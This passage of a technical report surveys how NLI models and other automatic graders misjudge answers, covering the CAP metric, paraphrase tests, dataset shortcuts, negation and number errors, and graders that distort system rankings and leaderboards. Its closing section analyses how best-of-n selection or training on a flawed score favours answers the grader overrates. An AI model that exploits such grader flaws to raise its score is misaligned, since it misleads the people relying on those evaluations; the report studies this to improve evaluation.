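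On the 7,827 held-out answers, CAP's rank correlation with the intended order was 0.60. The best of the five other metrics was COMET, at 0.27, which was trained to rate machine translations. The word-overlap metrics and BERTScore were all below 0.2. In pairs of answers from differently ranked classes, CAP gave the better answer the higher score 77.7% of the time, compared with 61.1% for COMET and 50% for random scores.

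This is a large improvement over text-similarity metrics, but those are weak competitors. The main comparison includes no LLM judge and no other NLI metric, so it doesn't show that CAP is the best way to use an NLI model. In the search for good weights, which used 1,000 other answers, averaging the two entailment probabilities gave a rank correlation of 0.56 and a pairwise accuracy of 75.3%. The chosen weights gave 0.59 and 77.0%. Most of CAP's advantage therefore seems to come from using an NLI model in both directions rather than from the particular weights.

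### Tracing the failures

CAP ranked correct answers with valid extra detail above partial answers in only 16% of pairs, far worse than chance. We can see why from the scores the formula would return with a perfect NLI model. The table compares those scores with the averages on the 1,638 relabelled answers, using the human labels. We assume that the reference neither supports nor rules out the alternative answers or the valid extra detail.

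| Class | CAP with a perfect NLI model | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Equivalent | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Alternative | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Valid extra detail | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Partial | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| False extra detail | 0.15 to 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Wrong | 0 to 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Contradictory | 0 | 0.04 |

(The ranges depend on whether the false material contradicts the reference or is merely absent from it.)

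The actual average scores follow those of a perfect NLI model fairly closely, so the main failures come from the formula and the reference. Partial answers score 0.28 higher than answers with valid extra detail, and a perfect model would widen this gap to 0.49, so a better model could make this failure worse.

Different weights wouldn't solve the problem either. Whatever the weights, a perfect model gives true and false extra detail the same score if the reference mentions neither, so partial answers can't rank between the two as intended. Yotkova and colleagues report five combinations of weights, with the reference-to-answer direction counting for 0.3 to 0.85 of the score. Each put 4 of the 25 pairs of class averages in the wrong order.

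Alternative answers fail because they are scored against the reference. They were meant to be correct without entailing the reference or being entailed by it, so a perfect model would give them at most 0.30. An NLI model with no other source of facts can't distinguish such an answer from a wrong one that the reference doesn't contradict. CAP still ranked alternative answers above wrong ones in 73% of pairs, perhaps because many of the wrong answers contradicted the reference.

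CAP also ranked valid extra detail above false extra detail in 69% of pairs, which is surprising if the reference mentions neither. Yotkova and colleagues attribute this to false details raising the probability of contradiction. Some false details may have conflicted with the reference. The NLI model may have learned relevant facts during its original training, or Claude may have written false details in a recognisable style. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

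Some errors arise before the NLI model runs, when a smaller model turns the question and answer into a sentence. Human reviewers judged 90% of 1,353 generated sentences correct. But when the question came with background sentences, 33% of the results were unusable and another 10% changed the meaning.

### The same classes in real answers

Yotkova and colleagues also had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-8B answer about 1,000 of the questions, and people sorted the answers into the eight classes. Each cell in the table gives the average CAP score, with the number of answers in brackets. The table leaves out exact and contradictory answers.

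| Class | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 0.79 (268) | 0.71 (232) | 0.80 (296) |
| Alternative | 0.32 (235) | 0.27 (102) | 0.30 (242) |
| Valid extra detail | 0.40 (213) | 0.44 (114) | 0.47 (225) |
| Partial | 0.36 (37) | 0.49 (251) | 0.47 (73) |
| False extra detail | 0.37 (6) | 0.39 (7) | 0.28 (16) |
| Wrong | 0.26 (123) | 0.39 (206) | 0.23 (91) |

Alternative answers again score low, averaging 0.27 to 0.32, compared with 0.71 to 0.80 for equivalent answers. Gemini's correct alternatives even score lower on average than its wrong answers. Alternatives make up almost a quarter of the answers from GPT-4o and Qwen, probably because many exam questions have several good answers without the multiple-choice options.

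The preference for partial answers mostly disappears when the answers come from real models. Their partial answers average 0.36 to 0.49, far below the 0.78 in the controlled test, and only Gemini's partial answers score higher than its answers with valid extra detail. A likely reason is that Claude was told to write a strict subset of the reference, whereas a model that leaves something out may also add something else, so that the reference no longer entails the answer.

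Answers with false extra detail were about an eighth of the controlled dataset but only 6 of GPT-4o's 999 answers. A grader could get every such answer wrong and barely change GPT-4o's average here. These models were told to write short exam-style answers, so the share could be much higher among longer answers.

### A paraphrase against a near-copy

In *MENLI*, Chen and Eger (2022) used a simpler test of whether metrics respond to meaning or wording. For each reference, they paired a paraphrase that keeps the meaning with a near-copy that changes it. A metric passes if it gives the paraphrase the higher score.

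In one reference text, the organisation Freedom House downgrades Mali to "not free". A paraphrase states the same facts in different words, while a near-copy replaces "Mali" with "Melissa". The similarity metric BLEURT fails by scoring the near-copy higher, at 0.83 against 0.79 for the paraphrase. An NLI model gives the paraphrase 0.98 and the near-copy 0.03.

Nine types of edit changed the meaning by adding or omitting words, inserting or removing a negation, or changing a number, name, pronoun, noun, verb or adjective. Three others damaged only the language, for example by shuffling the words or adding a spelling mistake. The texts were translations and news summaries. The table shows how often each metric passed the tests that used the nine meaning-changing edits and how well its scores correlated with human ratings of individual translations.

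| Metric | Translations | Summaries | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa NLI model | 92% | 91% | 0.45 |
| DeBERTa NLI model | 92% | 84% | 0.44 |
| BARTScore (F version) | 78% | 79% | 0.59 |
| BERTScore | 61% | 57% | 0.62 |
| ROUGE (word overlap) | 29% | 12% | 0.43 |

ROUGE does worse than chance because the near-copy shares almost every word with the reference. The NLI models do best, but their scores match human ratings of translations less well than BARTScore's or BERTScore's. One reason may be that human ratings also reflect fluency, and the NLI models were mostly at chance on the edits that damaged only the language. This weakness matters less for grading answers, where a spelling mistake usually shouldn't affect the verdict.

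Chen and Eger got better results by combining the two kinds of metric. They rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1, then took a weighted average:

combined score = *w* × NLI score + (1 − *w*) × similarity score

A small *w* is often enough to reverse BLEURT's ranking. If we skip the rescaling and set *w* to 0.2, the Mali paraphrase gets 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.79, or about 0.83, and the near-copy gets about 0.67. The order reverses because BLEURT scored the near-copy only slightly higher, while the paraphrase has a much higher NLI score.

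For translations, values of *w* between 0.2 and 0.3 improved agreement with human ratings by 5–6% on average and results on the paired test by 14–16%. For summaries, the best value was 0.8, and both measures improved by about 25–30%. Someone grading answers would have to find a suitable weight on their own data, since the best value differed so much between these two tasks.

The pass rates also depend on how hard the pairs are. Chen and Eger chose paraphrases that looked different from the reference and errors that barely changed it. When they changed a number and added a negation in the same near-copy, accuracy rose by 28 points on average, because the near-copy then looked less like the reference. A pass shows only that the paraphrase scored higher than the near-copy, so both could still fall on the same side of a grader's threshold.

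### More errors, and edits that should change nothing

*Can We Trust the Judges?* tests whether scores keep falling as an answer gets worse. The researchers took 100 paragraph-length answers to Google search questions and had a language model write four increasingly false versions of each. For an answer about American Independence Day, the first false version gives the wrong month, and the last says the independence was from Spain.

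In one method, a language model split the texts into claims, and the NLI classifier used in CAP checked them. The Kendall correlation between this method's scores and the version number was −0.94 or −0.96, depending on which model split the text. (Kendall's correlation compares rankings, and −1 would mean that the score fell at every step.) Six language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters judged the whole answer instead, and their correlations were between −0.70 and −0.86. When GPT-4o-mini replaced the NLI classifier in checking the claims, the correlation was −0.95, so the advantage over the judges probably comes from splitting the answer into claims and counting them.

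A grader that lowered its score after any edit would do well on this test, so a second test with harmless edits is also needed. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite summaries in seven ways that should preserve their accuracy, such as replacing words with synonyms or simplifying sentences. They then scored both versions against the source documents.

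The scores of all six metrics changed to some extent. Scores from the two versions of SummaC, which use ordinary NLI models, changed moderately, mainly with shorter summaries and with negations that keep the meaning, such as "did not reject" for "accepted". MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for fact-checking, was steadier but also had trouble with these negations, especially in legal texts. The researchers checked the rewrites with an NLI model, which could share the weaknesses being tested, and no person confirmed that each rewrite was accurate. Some rewrites may therefore have changed the meaning, which would justify a change in score.

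### Clues in the hypothesis

Many NLI errors come from the training data. The crowd workers who wrote the caption dataset of Bowman and colleagues had to write a sentence for each label, and their habits left clues to the label in their wording. According to *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), neutral hypotheses written by people often contain modifiers such as "tall" and "sad" or superlatives such as "favorite". Adding a detail that the caption doesn't mention is an easy way to write a neutral sentence.

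To measure the effect, researchers train a hypothesis-only baseline, which *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) defines as a classifier that ignores the premise. If the three labels are equally common, it should be right about a third of the time. On the caption dataset, however, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* reports 64% accuracy for a simple classifier and 72% for BERT. The same classifiers scored 82% and 88% on pairs written by GPT-4, so replacing crowd workers with a language model doesn't remove the clues.

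Recent language models can still use cues in the wording of the hypotheses. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), models given only the hypotheses from MultiNLI kept 26–51% of their above-chance performance. On yes-or-no biomedical questions, they kept 64–89% without the evidence, even though the wording of the questions contained no clues to the answers. The models had most likely already learned the facts.

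How much this matters for grading depends on the direction of the test. In the answer-to-reference direction, the hypothesis is the reference, which is usually true. A model that judged it from its own knowledge would tend to accept it regardless of the answer, and so grade too leniently. In the reference-to-answer direction, relying on its own knowledge could help the model accept true details and reject false ones, but clues in the answer's wording could also affect the score. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* tested large language models. A small NLI classifier may have learned fewer facts and rely more on wording.

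### Word overlap

Another shortcut is to assume entailment when the two texts share most of their words. HANS, a test set from 2019, contains pairs for which this assumption fails. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) lists its three patterns, which the following examples illustrate:

- **Lexical overlap.** The hypothesis rearranges words from the premise. "The judge advised the scientist" does not entail "The scientist advised the judge", an example from *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025).
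- **Subsequence.** The hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. "The teacher near the students left" does not entail "The students left".
- **Constituent.** The hypothesis is a complete clause or phrase from the premise. "If the bus stopped, the passengers got off" does not entail "The bus stopped".

The same mistake in a grader would accept "Brazil beat Germany" when the reference is "Germany beat Brazil".

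BERT, a model from 2018, fails this test almost completely after ordinary training. In *UNMASK* (2026), it correctly rejected only 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% of the false hypotheses in the three groups, while recognising more than 97% of the true ones. Its overall accuracy was 52%, close to what it would get by always answering "entailment". The best correction method in the study raised this to 65%. Another method, in *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), reached 63% by searching for shortcuts automatically. That method never identified word overlap as a shortcut, because it could not represent the relation between the two sentences.

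Newer classifiers do better. *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) reports 79% accuracy on HANS for one version of DeBERTa-large. Half of the pairs are true entailments, so the model could still have accepted up to 42% of the false hypotheses. However, HANS consists of unusual sentences that real answers seldom resemble.

Small changes in vocabulary cause less trouble. *MERGE* (2025) replaces single words in NLI pairs without changing the correct label. When a model classified the original pair correctly, it also got 97% of the variants right, compared with about 80% when it got the original wrong. A grader would therefore usually give the same verdict if one word in an answer were replaced without affecting whether the answer was correct.

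### Negation

*Peel, Don't Whack* again finds that contradictions in MultiNLI often contain words such as "no", so a model can learn to treat negation itself as a sign of contradiction. This shortcut gives the right result when a near-copy in Chen and Eger's test adds "not" to the reference, so high accuracy on those pairs is weak evidence that a model understands negation. Mujahid and colleagues' equivalent negations are a better check because the shortcut gives the wrong result on them.

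Models can also miss negations when the texts share many words. In *Teaching a Language Model to Distinguish Between Similar Details*, Achard (2024) edited contradictory pairs to share more words while remaining contradictory. One edited premise describes a skateboarder who skates in a pool "and doesn't swim". A small model trained on captions classified this as entailing a sentence about swimming in the pool. The model's accuracy was 89% on ordinary test pairs and 62% on 100 edited ones. Further training on 100 similar examples, mixed with 200 ordinary ones, raised accuracy on the edited pairs to 75%.

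The 38% error rate on edited pairs is weak evidence about ordinary answers, because Achard first looked for edits that made the model err and then wrote more of the same kind. The model is also much weaker than the classifiers that most graders use.

### Numbers and dates

NLI models can be both too strict and too lenient about numbers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) warns that off-the-shelf models often fail to match "20" with "twenty", yet treat 20 December 1988 and 19 December 1988 as the same date. The paper doesn't report how often either error occurs.

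Chen and Eger's NLI models passed more than 90% of the number pairs, even though the paraphrases spelled the numbers out. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other findings. The near-copies in Chen and Eger's test used random numbers, such as 6.9 million for 1.3 million, which are easier to reject than a date one day off. Wrong calculations, which misled the NLI grader in the time-series study, are often close to the right result. Chen and Eger's models also only had to prefer the spelled-out number to a wrong one, not score it above a threshold.

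Larger models can err in the other direction. *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2026) describes a prompted language model that judged clinical-trial statements with edited numbers. Its F1 was 0.91 when the edit created a contradiction but only 0.54 when it rephrased the quantity. The model had particular trouble when the same quantity appeared in different units.

The simplest solution is to handle numbers and dates outside the NLI model. The temperature-scaling study converts number words to digits and all dates to one format, then compares the dates directly. If the reference gives only a year, any date in that year counts as correct.

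### Hedged and reported claims

An answer can mention the right fact without asserting it, as in "A friend claimed that Barcelona hosted the Games, but I doubt it". De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* that a DeBERTa model trained on MultiNLI often misses this distinction. The model classified a sentence in which a sales associate accuses a girl of stealing as entailing that the girl steals, and a sentence about a man who anticipated cold weather as entailing that he experienced it.

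These examples come from a small study in which two language models extracted statements from 30 short texts and people labelled each statement as factual, deducible or wrong. The NLI model accepted 85–97% of the factual statements. It accepted between 0% and 86% of the wrong ones, depending on the texts and on which language model extracted the statements. Some of those groups were probably tiny, so the range mainly shows that the NLI model is unreliable on wrong statements.

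A grader could also make the opposite mistake and reject "I think it was probably Barcelona" for being unsure. AlMannaa and colleagues saw signs of this in answers about hospital records, but they didn't vary the hedging separately. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) used 2,000 answers from GPT-4 and Bing Chat, with versions that expressed certainty, doubt or neither, and people checked that the wording stayed natural. The test was designed for LLM judges, but an NLI grader could score the same answers. The researcher would first need to decide whether a correct guess should get full marks, since an entailment model may reasonably treat "probably Barcelona" as weaker than "Barcelona".

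## Errors that distort comparisons between systems

Researchers often grade thousands of answers to find out which system is better. Using one fixed evaluator for every system doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the evaluator can make more mistakes on one system's answers than on another's. This differential error can create a score gap between equally good systems or reverse the order of unequal ones.

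### Two equally good systems

Suppose two systems each answer 80% of the questions correctly, one in terse answers and the other in wordy ones. The evaluator passes 15% of the wrong answers from both. It passes 95% of the terse system's right answers but only 80% of the wordy system's, perhaps because the wordy answers contain details that the references lack. The measured scores are then:

- terse: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.79
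- wordy: 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.67

The wordy system would have to be right 98.5% of the time to get the same score as the other system. Adding questions would not remove the 12-point gap, because it is not a sampling error. With 1,000 questions per system, the gap has a margin of error of about four points, so it would be statistically significant even though the systems are equally accurate.

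Errors that are equal across systems do much less harm. If the evaluator passes 90% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones from every system, a system that is 80% correct scores 75% and one that is 70% correct scores 67.5%. In general,

measured gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the factor is 0.90 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.75, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 7.5 points. The order of the systems stays the same as long as the factor is positive and there are enough questions.

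Some results in earlier sections may reflect differential error. For example, Yao and Barbosa's DeBERTa grader agreed with people on 88.5% of one system's answers and 82.0% of another's. These figures are not conclusive, because agreement also depends on how often each system is right. Testing for differential error requires the grader's sensitivity and specificity on each system's answers separately.

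### Errors that share a cause with the score

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) studied how grading errors distort comparisons of uncertainty methods in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. An uncertainty method scores how unsure a language model is about each of its answers, and a good method gives wrong answers higher scores than right ones. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC, which requires knowing which answers are right, and they normally rely on an automatic grader for that.

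Santilli and colleagues first consider a grader whose mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, once we know whether the answer is really right. Let *a* be the share of accepted answers that are right and *b* the share of rejected answers that are wrong. Their result simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*a* + *b* − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

In the table of 100 invented answers in the first section, 63 of the 72 accepted answers were right and 21 of the 28 rejected ones were wrong, so the factor is 0.875 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.625. A method with a true AUROC of 0.80 would get about 0.69, and one with 0.70 would get about 0.63. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same but the values are too low.

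In the second case, the grader's mistakes are related to the uncertainty score, and the ranking can change. Suppose that half of a model's answers are short and half are long, that 80% of each are right, and that the grader passes short and long answers at the same rates as it does for the terse and wordy systems above. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so a method that simply calls long answers uncertain has a true AUROC of 0.5. But because the grader rejects more of the long answers, the measured AUROC rises to 0.58, an increase that a method ignoring length would not get.

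Real uncertainty methods do depend on length. One of the simplest multiplies the probabilities that the model gave each token of its answer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer gets 0.59 and a 20-token answer gets 0.12, so the longer answer looks more uncertain even though its tokens are just as probable. Other methods use the same product and may have the same problem.

### What happened with seven graders

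To see whether this matters in practice, Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods using seven kinds of grader. Four models with about 7 billion parameters each (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) answered questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and SimpleQA in a single brief sentence. The graders were:

- three measures of word overlap (ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and the F1 score from SQuAD),
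- two measures of similarity between neural representations of the texts (BERTScore and SentenceBERT),
- AlignScore, a classifier trained to judge whether one text supports another,
- the language model Qwen2.5-72B, prompted as a judge.

The ranking of the uncertainty methods changed with the grader. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer did about as well as more sophisticated methods under most of the word-overlap and similarity graders, but came last under AlignScore and the LLM judge. We would expect this pattern if those word-overlap and similarity graders penalised length.

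A human study then tested which graders agreed best with people. Qwen2.5-7B answered 150 questions from each of three of the datasets, and four people rated each of the 450 answers. They judged only whether an answer meant the same as the reference, without using their own knowledge, and accepted extra detail if it didn't introduce a contradiction. AlignScore and the LLM judge had the highest kappas with the raters, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that requires all the reference's words to appear in the answer in the same order. These three graders also ranked the uncertainty methods more consistently than the other graders did.

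Much of the disagreement between the metrics and human judges came from poorly chosen thresholds. SentenceBERT and the usual version of ROUGE-L were very sensitive to the threshold, and a bad choice could give nearly every answer the same label. The best threshold also differed between datasets and depended on how wordy the answers were. A single threshold therefore misgrades some systems more than others, because a value that suits a terse system will be too strict for a wordy one. AlignScore agreed well with human judges over a wide range of thresholds, and its scores didn't depend on answer length.

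AlignScore's success is encouraging for the use of small fixed graders. Santilli and colleagues group it with LLM judges and recommend the whole group, but AlignScore is a RoBERTa classifier, far smaller than Qwen2.5-72B. Although it is related to the NLI models in earlier sections, its training also covered question answering, paraphrasing, fact verification and several other tasks, so its success doesn't show that a classifier trained only on NLI data would do as well.

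The evidence on length is also limited. All the human-rated answers came from one model told to be brief, so they provide little evidence about answers of several paragraphs. The plots of score against length include only answers on which all the raters agreed, which are probably the easier ones.

Rare words are another possible shared cause, besides length. Santilli and colleagues suggest that they could raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce the overlap with the reference. They also warn against using the same language model in the uncertainty method and as the judge. The same problem can arise with an NLI grader, because semantic entropy, a popular uncertainty method, uses an NLI model to group a model's answers by meaning. If the same NLI model also grades those answers, a mistake about two dates, for example, could affect both the uncertainty score and the grade.

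### Choosing a favourable grader

If rankings depend on the grader, a researcher can make a method look better, deliberately or not, by choosing a grader that favours it. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) measured how much a method can gain this way. They counted how often each of 14 uncertainty methods finished in the top three on question-answering datasets. They did this first with results averaged over several LLM judges, as a reference, and then with the grader and settings that most favoured each method.

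Thirteen of the 14 methods finished in the top three more often under their most favourable grader than under the reference. For perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the frequency rose from 13% to 44%. For a method that uses only the least probable token, it rose from 13% to 50%.

Answer length rose from 31% to 56%. The 31% figure is notable because it comes from LLM judges, and Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last under such judges. The two studies used different models and data, and in some of these settings a model may write more when it doesn't know the answer. A correlation between length and measured correctness is therefore not always a grading error, and only human labels can show how much of it is real.

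Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the AUROC separately for several judges, with different models and prompts, and averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC could reach 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Averaging over four judges halved it, and using more than about ten helped little. Running a frozen NLI model again would give the same scores. Averaging over different NLI models could help, but only if they make different mistakes, and classifiers trained on the same data may well make the same ones.

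The researchers also used tasks where a program can check correctness exactly, such as writing text that meets specified constraints. On that task, most graders that compared the output with a reference failed to reproduce the true ranking of the uncertainty methods. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, produced rankings that correlated with the true one. A valid output can have a completely different meaning from the reference, which is an extreme case of the questions with several right answers discussed earlier. The study did not test NLI models as graders, but an entailment test against one reference would have the same problem.

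### When an NLI model and an LLM judge disagree

In *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, Kabongo and Guigue (2025) made a more direct comparison by grading six systems that explain why a shopper might like or dislike a product. A language model produced the references by splitting the reviews that the shoppers later wrote into short statements such as "the material feels cheap".

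Two graders estimated precision, the share of a system's statements that the reference supports. Llama-3.1-8B compared each statement with the whole reference. A DeBERTa NLI model compared each statement with one reference statement at a time and kept the highest entailment score. The table gives the average precision for mobile phones and accessories.

| System | LLM judge | NLI model |
|---|---|---|
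| XRec | 32.3% | 10.4% |
| Att2Seq | 28.2% | 11.0% |
| CER | 26.0% | 18.8% |
| PETER | 22.4% | 16.2% |
| PEPLER | 21.5% | 22.4% |
| NRT | 11.1% | 24.8% |

The LLM judge and the NLI model rank the systems in almost exactly opposite orders, with a Spearman correlation of −0.94. Chance can't explain this, because each average covers nearly 29,000 test cases. The correlation is also negative for clothing, beauty and sports products, and positive only for toys (0.60). XRec, the only system built on a large language model, ranks first under the LLM judge and last under the NLI model in four of the five categories.

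Part of the explanation may be that the NLI model never receives the whole reference, so it misses support spread over several statements. NRT may have benefited from writing a few statements that are common in reviews and therefore easy to match. The NLI model gave it the highest precision for phones but a recall of only 3.7%. Kabongo and Guigue consider the LLM judge's results more consistent, but they didn't compare either grader with human ratings, so we don't know which ranking is more accurate.

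All six systems score poorly under both graders, with no precision figure above 33% in any category. Changing the grader can therefore alter the ranking of systems without altering a broad conclusion like this one.

### How a fixed evaluator ages

Differential error can also arise between old and new systems. The evaluator stays the same, but newer systems write longer answers or use a different style. Suppose a system improves from 80% to 90% correct, but its answers become wordier and the evaluator passes 80% of the right ones instead of 95%. If the evaluator passes 15% of wrong answers in both cases, the measured score falls from 79% to 73.5% even though the system has improved.

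Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared hallucination detectors in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, and their results suggest that this kind of ageing happens. They used four sets of summaries that people had checked against the source documents. The summaries in AggreFact came from models that predate ChatGPT, such as BART. Those in RAGTruth and TofuEval came from early chatbots and models of similar age, and those in FaithBench came from ten newer models, including GPT-4o. The table gives the detectors' balanced accuracy on whole summaries, where guessing would score 50%.

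| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0-Open | 78.9% | 53.4% | 56.5% | 50.5% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| AlignScore (large) | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 65.9% |

HHEM-1.0-Open, a small classifier from 2023, nearly matches GPT-4o on the oldest summaries but performs close to chance on the others. AlignScore also does badly on the newer summaries, so its good results on one-sentence answers don't hold for every task.

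These differences don't measure ageing alone, because the source documents changed along with the models. The FaithBench figures are especially hard to interpret, since FaithBench selected articles on which detectors had often disagreed. RAGTruth is better evidence, because GPT-4o did as well there as on AggreFact, so the RAGTruth summaries are not harder for every detector.

A detector's accuracy also depends on how people use it. When Tamber and colleagues split the summaries into claims and tested each claim separately, the accuracy of HHEM-1.0-Open rose from 53% to 66% on RAGTruth but didn't improve on TofuEval.

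### A leaderboard that replaced its evaluator and its test set

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, built HHEM for a public leaderboard it launched in 2023. Language models summarise articles, and the leaderboard reports each model's hallucination rate, the share of its summaries that score below 0.5. The first evaluator was similar to the NLI models in this report. Vectara trained DeBERTa on NLI data and then on examples labelled for factual consistency. Its input was limited to 512 tokens for the article and summary combined.

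In 2024 the company replaced this evaluator. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* illustrates the reason with a summary that named the director and writers of the film *Boyhood*, although the source passage named neither. The old evaluator gave the summary 0.98, which counts as consistent, and the new one gave it 0.26. The new evaluator could also handle 4,096 tokens. The leaderboard's ranking changed at the same time, but the new ranking also covers different models, so the effect of the evaluator alone is hard to see.

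The same post gives a possible example of the version changes described in the first section. Vectara ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges with the same prompt template as an earlier study and got nearly the reverse of that study's precision and recall. The company suspects that OpenAI had updated the models in between, but didn't test this.

The second evaluator also has weaknesses. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares the evaluator's open version with HHEM-2.3, the commercial model that the leaderboard now uses. In every article-length group of RAGTruth summaries, the open version caught at most 38% of hallucinated summaries, while HHEM-2.3 caught at least 76%. With longer sources, the open version's balanced accuracy fell from 72% to 63% on one set of interview summaries but rose from 63% to 79% on a set of meeting summaries. Vectara sells HHEM-2.3 and so has a commercial interest in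 the comparison, but Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work there, also report that the open version has serious limitations.

Vectara's original 1,000 articles also became less useful for separating the best models, which Vectara found had clustered at the top of the leaderboard. It replaced them with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and changed the instructions for the summaries. Differential error is particularly damaging when systems are this close. Suppose one system is 98% correct and another 97%, and the evaluator passes 94% of the first system's right answers and 96% of the second's. If it passes 15% of wrong answers from both, the measured scores are 92.4% and 93.6%, which puts the weaker system first.

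Hallucination rates were much higher on the new articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while the newer and more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Several other reasoning models were above 10%. These models may add more unsupported material, or the evaluator may raise more false alarms because of how they write, or both. Separating these explanations would require human labels for each model's summaries. False alarms may also contribute to the higher rates on long and complex articles, which Vectara attributes to the difficulty of the articles.

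Rates from the old leaderboard are not directly comparable with rates from the new one because the articles and the instructions both changed, so Vectara reran many of the older models. When only the evaluator changes, grading every system's stored answers again with the new evaluator avoids having to rerun the systems. Scoring the same answers with both versions also shows which systems the change helps.

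### Agreement on answers and agreement on rankings

An evaluator can agree with people on most individual answers and still rank systems incorrectly. The evaluator in the first example agrees with people on 93% of the terse system's answers and 81% of the wordy system's, or 87% on average, yet it reports a 12-point gap between equal systems. A worse evaluator that misjudges a quarter of right answers and a quarter of wrong ones, whichever system wrote them, agrees with people only 75% of the time. But it gives both systems 65% and so correctly reports a tie.

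The less accurate evaluator reduces statistical power because it halves every real gap between systems. Detecting a difference between systems that are 80% and 70% correct takes about five times as many questions as it would with perfect grading. This evaluator may still be preferable for comparing systems, because more questions can reduce random noise but not differential error. The evaluator with 87% agreement is the better choice for judging whether a particular answer is right.

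Ranking agreement therefore needs its own test. Tamber and colleagues used the human labels in FaithBench, which cover ten models' summaries of 75 articles, to rank the models by how often they hallucinated. The Vectara leaderboard, which then used HHEM-2.1-Open, put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in the opposite order. A random ranking would reverse 22.5 pairs on average and would reverse 16 or fewer about 15% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the leaderboard's order reflected human judgement at all.

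FaithBench was a hard test for HHEM because its articles were chosen partly based on HHEM's disagreements with other detectors. The leaderboard also ranked models on its full set of articles, while people labelled only 75. With so few articles, the human ranking of closely matched models is uncertain.

An LLM judge called FaithJudge reversed only six pairs. Its prompt included human annotations of the other nine summaries of the same article, so it depends on labels that most researchers don't have. Even with these annotations, its errors differed between systems. It flagged fewer hallucinated summaries from Command-R, Mistral and Qwen than people did, which would make those models look better than they are.

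The human ranking also changed with the definition of a hallucination. The annotators distinguished unwanted additions from benign ones, which are absent from the article but supported by general knowledge. An entailment test against the article should reject both. A system that often adds true background information would therefore rank lower with an entailment grader than with readers who object only to false or unsupported claims, even if the grader classified every pair of texts correctly.

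## What happens when models are trained or selected on the score

The agreement figures in earlier sections come from answers that were not selected by score. But developers also use scores to keep the highest-scoring of several answers, or to train a model to write answers that score well. Both practices favour answers that the evaluator scores too highly, so scores that match human judgement on ordinary answers may match it much less closely on the answers these practices produce.

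### Picking the best of several answers

Suppose a model answers the same question many times, and 70% of its answers are right and score about 0.9. Another 28% are wrong and score below 0.5. The other 2% are also wrong, but the NLI model mistakenly scores them 0.99. At a threshold of 0.5, this evaluator matches human judgement on 98% of answers, and its AUROC is 0.93.

We draw *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. That answer is right if the draw contains at least one right answer and none of the overrated ones, and the probability of this is 0.98^*n* − 0.28^*n*.

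| Answers drawn | Chance that the top-scoring answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |

Sampling a few extra answers helps, because the evaluator filters out most of the wrong ones. With many more, the sample almost always includes one that the evaluator scores too highly. The average score of the chosen answer keeps rising as the sample grows, so the problem can't be detected from the scores.

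*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates a similar curve for a small set of possible outputs. As the number of samples grows to 4,096, true quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10. The overrated outputs in that example were rare at first. When the model already produced the output with the largest error often, selection made quality worse from the start.

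Selection depends on which answers get the very highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats it as a competition between the top scores of right answers and those of wrong ones. If both sets of scores follow bell curves and the wrong answers' scores are more spread out, the top score eventually goes to a wrong answer as more answers are sampled, even if right answers score higher on average. Accuracy and AUROC depend on all the answers, so they are poor measures of how the top scores compare.

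Selection doesn't always lower quality. Suppose that each score is the answer's true quality plus random error, and that both follow bell curves. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the best score then overstates the real gain:

overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × *σ* × *κ*

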